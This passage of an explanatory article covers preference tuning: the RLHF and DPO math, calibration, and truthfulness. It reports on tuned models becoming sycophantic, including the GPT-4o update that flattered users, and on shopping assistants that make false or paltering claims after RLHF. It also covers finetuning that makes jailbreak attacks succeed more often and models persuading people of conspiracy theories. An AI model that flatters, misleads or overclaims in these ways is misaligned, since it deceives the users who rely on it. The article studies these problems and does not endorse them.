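|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
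| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

At β = 1, the best probability of correcting the myth is 0.54. A model that always corrected it would earn the full reward, but the penalty would be larger than the reward. At β = 2, the penalty counts half as much, and the best probability rises to 0.76.

A short derivation gives the best probabilities for any set of answers. Let p₀(y) be the old probability of answer y, p(y) the new one and r(y) the reward. Multiplying the objective by β doesn't change where its maximum is, and turns it into the average, over the tuned model's answers, of

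β·r(y) − ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

This is the same as −ln(p(y) / (p₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)))). The products p₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)) don't usually add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

p*(y) = p₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z

The objective is then ln Z − KL(p ‖ p*). Training can't change ln Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the objective is highest when p equals p*. At that maximum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·reward). Actual training only approximates this, because it adjusts shared parameters using a limited number of samples.

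### How far tuning can move an answer

When there are two types of answer, tuning multiplies the odds of one type by exp(β × its reward advantage over the other). A correction with a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. If its reward advantage is 1, tuning at β = 1 multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises them to 1.16 and the probability to 0.54. At β = 2, the factor is 7.39 and the probability rises to 0.76.

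The factor 2.72 is also the raters' odds of preferring the correction, 73 to 27. So at β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. At β = 2, they are the starting model's odds multiplied by the square of the raters' odds.

An answer type that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches only 0.027 with the same advantage at β = 1, and 0.07 at β = 2. To reach 0.50 at β = 1, it would need an advantage of 4.6, meaning raters preferred it 99% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0 would stay at 0. So tuning mostly reweights what the model already tends to say. This fits Lambert's view that later training mostly draws out what the base model already contains.

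It also means that tuning has little effect when the starting model almost always gives the same type of answer. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a type's probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.50 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. If the starting model corrects the myth 99% of the time, raters' preference for agreement, one source of sycophancy, will have little effect. A reward advantage of 1 for confirming the myth would lower corrections only to 97% at β = 1. If the model started at 30%, the same advantage would lower corrections to 14%.

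Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, although it doesn't train the model further. It generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. If corrections always score higher than confirmations and make up 30% of the answers, the best of four will be a correction 76% of the time, because the chance of four confirmations is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If corrections make up only 1% of the answers, that 76% falls to 4%.

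How much tuning changes an answer's probability depends on β and the rewards. At β = 10, an advantage of 1 would raise an answer's probability from 0.01 to above 0.99. The spread of rewards within a type of answer also matters, because the exponential gives rare, very high rewards a lot of weight. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of confirmations have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, have a reward of 3. Confirmations have a lower average reward, 0.3, yet at β = 1 the share of corrections falls from 30% to about 20%, because each charming confirmation has its weight multiplied by about 20 before the division by Z. At β = 0.1 the share of corrections would rise slightly, so stronger optimization can reverse the direction of a change, as Shapira and colleagues point out.

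### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a great deal of sampling during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same ideal result without either. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the ideal result and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β)·ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) + (1/β)·ln Z

Computing Z would require summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. The difference depends only on how much the tuned model has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to the starting model, which is easy to compute.

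DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes the negative log probability of the rater's choice. This is the reward model's loss, applied directly to the language model. When training begins, the tuned model is identical to the starting model, so the implied preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training has raised the probability of a correction from 0.30 to 0.54 and lowered the probability of a confirmation from 0.70 to 0.46. At β = 1, the implied reward difference is ln(0.54/0.30) − ln(0.46/0.70), or about 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the correction. If 73% of raters chose the correction, the average loss is at its minimum, and the model gives the same probabilities as it would under RLHF.

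Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

The match with RLHF holds for the ideal result, which training may not reach. If only one rater has compared a pair of answers, the loss for that pair keeps falling however large the implied difference between them becomes. The loss also depends only on the ratio between the changes in the two answers' probabilities, so if training halved both probabilities, the loss would stay the same and the lost probability would go to answers that no rater had seen.

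In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO. Lambert is more cautious, estimating that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at much lower cost. DPO was the dominant method for open models in 2024.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert says that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI. Developers write principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and give them to a language model along with a prompt and two answers. The model uses the principles to choose between the answers. Its choices then train a reward model or serve as data for DPO, as human choices would. A well-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022.

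The formulas stay the same, but people now write principles instead of judging each answer, and the rewards reflect how the judging model applies those principles. A principle such as "prefer the accurate answer" helps only when the judging model can identify the accurate answer. If it treats the Great Wall myth as true, it will choose the answer that confirms the myth, and tuning will make such answers more likely.

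### Why reweighting can break calibration

Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer 60% of the time on each of a set of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them, so the model is calibrated. Then suppose raters give that answer a reward advantage of 2, whether or not it is right. At β = 1, the odds of the model giving that answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, or a probability of about 92%, although the answer is still right on only 60% of the questions.

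The new probability would be justified if the raters had independent evidence about the answers, strong enough to multiply the odds that this answer is right by 7.39. It would then be right about 92% of the time. But if the raters preferred it for its style or confident tone, the increase in probability would not be justified.

The model may still look better to a developer who measures only accuracy. If each question has only two possible answers, a randomly sampled answer is right 52% of the time before tuning and 58% after, because the tuned model gives its most likely answer more often.

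Next-word prediction usually corrects this kind of overconfidence, because lowering the model's confidence would reduce its loss. Kalai and colleagues used this argument for a single confidence threshold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies it to every level of confidence and proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment to its confidence would lower its loss.

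They then argue, but only partly prove, that a model will learn these adjustments during pretraining when they are easy to learn. To make one, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it generates the first word. This is plausible for a trivia question but less so for a long calculation. The argument also applies to instruction tuning, which uses cross-entropy on text as well. It doesn't apply to RLHF or DPO, because their losses don't score the model's probabilities against the correct answers, but models tuned with these methods could still be calibrated.

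### Calibration before and after tuning

In the best-known early example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration, or how closely its confidence matched its accuracy, was worse after tuning. Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models.

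*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measures a model's confidence by the probabilities the model gives the four options. It also tests the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks text as the user's or the assistant's.

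| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration was worse after tuning in all six pairs, though average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 with the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training. But the tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

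Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating preference tuning's effect on calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as their theory predicts. The comparison covers only one model family, and DPO also introduced new data, but the result makes it harder to attribute the miscalibration to instruction tuning alone.

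The amount of variation among Llama 2's answers to a question is a weaker sign of error in the chat version than in the base version. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, sampled 12 answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied. If a model is less consistent when it is wrong, this variation can separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for this separation was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions.

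AUROC measures only ranking, although Cox and colleagues call these calibration results. The chat model's AUROC was lower partly because the model was sensitive to wording. When the researchers spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, its AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model's barely changed. The chat model had also been instruction-tuned, so RLHF may not account for the whole difference.

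*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version with additional RLHF, on 200 factual questions. It measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Nemotron was slightly better calibrated. Its root-mean-square calibration error, which is like ECE but gives large gaps more weight, was 0.325, compared with 0.365 for the Llama model. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.498 compared with 0.591, which is no better than chance.

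These results are compatible because a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. But they are weak evidence about RLHF. The AUROC was already low, and a difference of 0.09 on 200 questions could partly be noise. The starting model's figures also match the ones Matta and colleagues list for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so that model had apparently already been through preference tuning. If so, the comparison shows the effect of further tuning rather than the effect of tuning a base model.

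Tuned models are usually less calibrated than base models, and the DPO comparison suggests that preference tuning is at least partly responsible. But the size of the effect varies widely between models, and calibration error and ranking can move in opposite directions. Most comparisons also change both the data and the objective.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably fix poor calibration. Some earlier studies found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format. Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own message than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending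 on how confidence was measured. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

### Six finetuning objectives on the same data

To find out what the objective contributes, one would need to change it and keep everything else the same. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tried to do this, though for safety rather than calibration. They took models that had already been tuned and finetuned them further on harmless material: school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Even harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals. The model, the training settings and, for the most part, the data were the same for all six objectives:

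- Supervised finetuning is next-word prediction on the correct answers.
- DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the supervised loss.
- KL-regularized finetuning adds a charge for moving away from the starting model.
- Conditional finetuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behavior before the prompt.
- Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model ties such behavior to the request.

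Vennemeyer and colleagues then sent the models harmful requests written to get around refusals, and used a classifier to measure how often these attacks succeeded. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of finetuning, the choice of objective made little difference to safety. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the success rates diverged sharply. They rose fastest with supervised finetuning and DPO and were lowest with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics finetuning, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But the model trained with ORPO solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

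Averages over all the training budgets show less of a pattern. For the mathematics data, the average success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised finetuning, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with KL-regularized finetuning, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe that last method as protective. For the other three datasets, all the averages were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. These averages include the small budgets, so they may hide differences at the large ones, but they don't support a firm ranking of the objectives.

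The KL penalty had a clearer effect on how closely the models' answers matched narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits. The match increased at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with supervised finetuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL-regularized finetuning produced no statistically significant change.

The training data differed slightly because DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as rejected examples. This could explain why ORPO did better than supervised finetuning, but not why it did better than DPO. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's supervised term keeps the model close to the preferred answers, whereas DPO constrains only the comparison between two answers.

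The study tested only mid-sized models and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, so larger models or full finetuning could behave differently. All the attacks relied on the wording of a prompt, so the results don't cover attacks that unfold over a long conversation or use outside tools. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scores stayed roughly stable for most objectives as training continued, even where the models' safety changed.

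## Preference tuning and truthfulness

Preference-tuned models usually repeat fewer common misconceptions than their base models. But tuning can also lead a model to agree with users' false beliefs, or to make claims that its own information doesn't support.

### Gains on common misconceptions

OpenAI measured the effect early on with InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 finetuned with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), InstructGPT made small but significant gains on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, without being told to be truthful. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt asked for "I have no comment" in cases of doubt, InstructGPT tended to give uninformative answers rather than confident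 falsehoods, and it did this better than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Increasing model size alone would not have closed the remaining gap with humans. An appendix to *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the test, extrapolates InstructGPT models' scores on the test's multiple-choice version to larger models. A model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as the largest InstructGPT, would score 48%, compared with 95% for humans.

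Tuning made a bigger difference to GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the earlier GPT-3.5, but RLHF brought large improvements. GPT-4 chose "yes" when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, rather than the proverb that you can't. It still missed a question about a rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could come from training on them.

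RLHF doesn't seem to have given GPT-4 more knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base and tuned versions did equally well on average. But when a model has enough information to answer correctly and still outputs a popular misconception, preference tuning can fix the error by making the correct answer more likely.

Evidence from inside the models also supports this conclusion. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" through a model and replaced one of its internal states with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris. If this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that state carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated the test at every position and layer to map where the model stores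 such facts. For Llama, the maps before and after tuning had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The direction in the models' activations that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, while the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. The statements were simple and unambiguous, so the result may not extend to subjects on which the training text contains conflicting claims.

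More recent experiments also show gains, though they start from models that developers have already tuned. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that RLHF and a related method substantially improved truthfulness over prompting and ordinary supervised finetuning, but that balancing accuracy against hallucination remained difficult.

A tuned model's default answers about conspiracy theories can differ a lot from what it will argue on request. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Several leading models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling models to give only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies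 much less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The study did not test base models for comparison, but it suggests that a model's reluctance to spread conspiracy theories depends on its developer's choices and doesn't come automatically with tuning.

### When tuning increases sycophancy

Sycophancy often increases after preference tuning, and Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition for this under the ideal result of RLHF.

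For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let A(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. RLHF ideally multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, w(y) = exp(β·r(y)), and divides by Z, the average weight of the starting model's answers. The new probability of agreement is therefore the average of A·w, divided by Z. Subtracting the old probability, which is the average of A, gives

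change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / Z

Here Cov(A, w) is the covariance, the average of A·w minus the product of the averages of A and w. Tuning makes a model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when this covariance is positive, which means the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight than its correcting ones. The theorem holds for any behavior one can score, such as rudeness or length.

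Suppose the starting model confirms the Great Wall myth 30% of the time, and confirmations get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0. At β = 1 the weights are 2.72 and 1, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52. The covariance is 0.82 − 0.3 × 1.52 = 0.36. Dividing by Z gives 0.24, so confirmations rise from 30% to 54%.

With only two types of answer, the covariance equals

p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers)

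where p is the starting probability of agreement. The factor p(1 − p) is the reason the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always corrects the myth.

But the model has to be confident in the correct answer given the user's message. A model that corrects the myth 99% of the time when the question is neutral may correct it less often when the user has already stated the wrong answer.

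When optimization is weak, the weights are close to 1 + β·r, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap

The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. At β = 0.1 and p = 30%, a gap of 1 raises agreement by about 2 percentage points. When β is small, the sign of the gap reliably indicates whether agreement will rise or fall. Under stronger optimization it may not, because a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

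The overall change in sycophancy is the average of these changes across prompts, so sycophancy can increase even if most prompts have a negative gap. This can happen if the model already corrects users on those prompts, and so has little room to improve, but was undecided on the prompts where the reward favors agreement, and so can change more.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* looks at whether tuning creates sycophancy or strengthens something already there.

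*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It focuses on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The heads involved in agreement already contributed to it in the base model, but the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect after tuning (0.116 compared with 0.051 on a normalized scale). This fits the idea that tuning amplifies existing tendencies, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the model's other training.

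### From raters' comparisons to the reward gap

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so if it scores agreement higher than correction, the cause should be in those choices. Shapira and colleagues show that the comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. A choice between two corrections gives the reward model no information about whether agreement is better than correction.

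They summarize the mixed pairs in a bias statistic:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, and the average is over pairs that the starting model would produce. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has learned them perfectly, each logarithm equals the agreeing answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. B is then the mean of these differences, so agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average exactly when B is positive.

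Weak tuning can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak tuning would make this model slightly less sycophantic.

Real choices won't fit the formula exactly. In that case the mean reward gap is at least

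B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, B has to exceed 0.22 to guarantee a gap in favor of agreement. That corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every pair.

Raters might favor agreement because they share the user's belief, or because agreeing seems kinder even when they don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief. Either way, raters could reward agreement with users on both sides of an issue, and balancing the opinions in the prompts wouldn't remove that bias.

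### The reward gap in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using questions from TruthfulQA, the trivia set TriviaQA and other sources. In some prompts, the user added an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

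The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer.

The two instructions may also have produced different styles. Supportive answers could be more confident or encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so part of the gap may come from style rather than agreement. Not every prompt contained a false belief, either. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore rough, and it also means the reward models favored correction on most prompts.

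Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They applied best-of-N selection to an instruction-tuned model that had not generated the original answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. This is partly expected, since best-of-N selection keeps answers that the reward model scores highly. But the average gap predicted the direction of the change even though it was measured on other models' answers, which is more informative. A version of the same model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but that comparison doesn't establish that the reward gap was the cause.

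### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

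OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The reward gap, which is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction, shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 1 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and tuning favors corrections. If its weight falls to 60%, the gap becomes +0.1 and tuning favors agreement, although neither signal has changed. The thumbs data also came from people rating answers to their own prompts, which is where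 Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

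This is OpenAI's own account, and it contains no measurements. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. Much of the behavior also concerned emotions and decisions, where agreement can be harmful without being factually false. Still, the case shows that a shift in the reward can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic while users' ratings improve.

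### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or 0 if this is negative. Take the case where every correction has a reward of 0.5, nine in ten confirmations have 0 and the tenth has 3. At β = 1, the average weights are 2.91 for confirmations and 1.65 for corrections, so λ is ln 1.76, or 0.57. With that penalty, confirmations stay at their original share. The relative probabilities of different confirmations are the same as under ordinary RLHF, and so are those of different corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the ordinary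 RLHF result in KL divergence.

The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model. If the starting model confirms the myth 70% of the time, the tuned model will too, unless the reward already favored corrections. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical. A single λ for all prompts with false beliefs is easier to use, but it holds agreement steady only on average.

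The penalty's weak point is detecting agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support a belief through what it leaves out. A detector will make mistakes, and tuning against it will favor answers that exploit those mistakes. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers need a way to find those prompts to avoid penalizing agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

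### Indifference to truth

A model can mislead people without agreeing with any belief of theirs. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply the idea to language models by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They estimate the belief p from the probability the model gives to a statement being true in a multiple-choice question. The claim y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

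1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a model gives five statements a 90% chance of being true and five others a 10% chance. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, the index is 0. If it also asserts three of the unlikely ones, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The sign of the correlation distinguishes such a model from an honest one.

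Liang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. In each, a user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't establish either. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

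| Assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | Claims the feature is present, after RLHF | Correct response, before RLHF | Correct response, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

The average of the three correct-response rates fell from 71% to 44%, with the largest drop in admitting that the information was missing. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

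The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The models' estimated beliefs still matched the product information fairly well, so Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduced the models' tendency to report the truth without impairing their ability to identify it. Du and colleagues similarly found that tuning leaves a model's internal representation of truth mostly intact.

Liang and colleagues also found that paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, increased by 57.8% after preference tuning, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. The estimated harm of paltering to the user's purchase decision nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their utility scale. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, four misleading techniques increased by only about 8 to 10%.

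The shopping experiment is close to a worst case because the models were small, the reward was immediate satisfaction, and users couldn't check the claims that pleased them. The labels for misleading techniques are also uncertain. Another language model assigned them, and it matched the human judges' majority label 70 to 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with one another. The false claims about product features are stronger evidence because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

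An older study found that tuning on general-purpose preference data made models less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tuned Llama 7B and three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by an average of 25%. The models' scores for agreeing with stereotypes also rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, though the models got better at recognizing immoral actions.

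Most of the loss in truthfulness came from supervised finetuning, before the models were trained on a preference objective (PPO or DPO). Supervised finetuning is next-word prediction on the answers that raters chose, and it also accounted for most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes. Li and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the data, which nobody had selected for truthfulness. The models' small size may also have contributed, since the smallest InstructGPT model became slightly less truthful too.

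### The objective or the comparison data

These results support two different views of preference tuning. One is that it inherently conflicts with truth because it rewards what people like. The other is that the objective is neutral and falsehoods come from comparisons that developers could improve.

Recent work on confidence gives some support to the view that the objective is at fault. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that when preference optimization has no limit on how far it separates preferred answers from rejected ones, it concentrates the model's probability on too few answers to factual questions. A model that was reasonably uncertain then, it says, produces confident hallucinations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue more broadly that training improves what developers measure, and that developers rarely measure calibration. That would be a fault in how developers use the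 objective, which they could correct.

The evidence suggests that sycophancy comes more from the preference data than from the training objective. In the theorem, the same objective increases or decreases agreement depending on the reward, and in the best-of-N test, selection made the model less sycophantic wherever corrections earned a higher reward. The gains on TruthfulQA would be hard to explain if preference tuning always made models less truthful. Two of InstructGPT's faults also seem to come from its data. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. OpenAI suspected this was because too few training prompts contained false premises. It also thought the model hedged too much on simple questions partly because raters were told to reward humility.

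But better data doesn't solve every problem. Raters may share the user's misconception or, like the users in the shopping experiment, lack the information to judge an answer. Even InstructGPT's trained raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Even with better data, tuning can make a model overconfident in answers that are usually right.

Errors in comparison data are easiest to correct when raters can check which answer is true. For those questions, developers can also reward correct answers directly instead of using raters' preferences.

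## Rewards for correct answers and for saying "I don't know"

Rewarding correct answers requires a checker. This can be a program that compares a number with an answer key, a set of tests for computer code, or a language model that judges whether a reply matches a reference answer. A model that falsely confirms that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon gets no reward, even if the user wants to hear it, so this kind of reward removes one source of sycophancy. Developers must also decide how much to reward "I don't know", which affects how often the model guesses.

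### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is still better at 1% confidence, because a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher average score when the search doesn't settle the question.

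The same scoring has a similar effect when developers use it as a training reward. On a training question, it makes the correct answer more likely and both wrong answers and "I don't know" less likely. The model can't reuse that answer on a different question, but it can carry over the habit of answering, because only answering ever earned a point in training.

Public benchmarks can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on them directly. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, so Kalai and colleagues argue that developers are in effect optimizing for these scores. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems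 such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a partly made-up answer could score higher than "I don't know".

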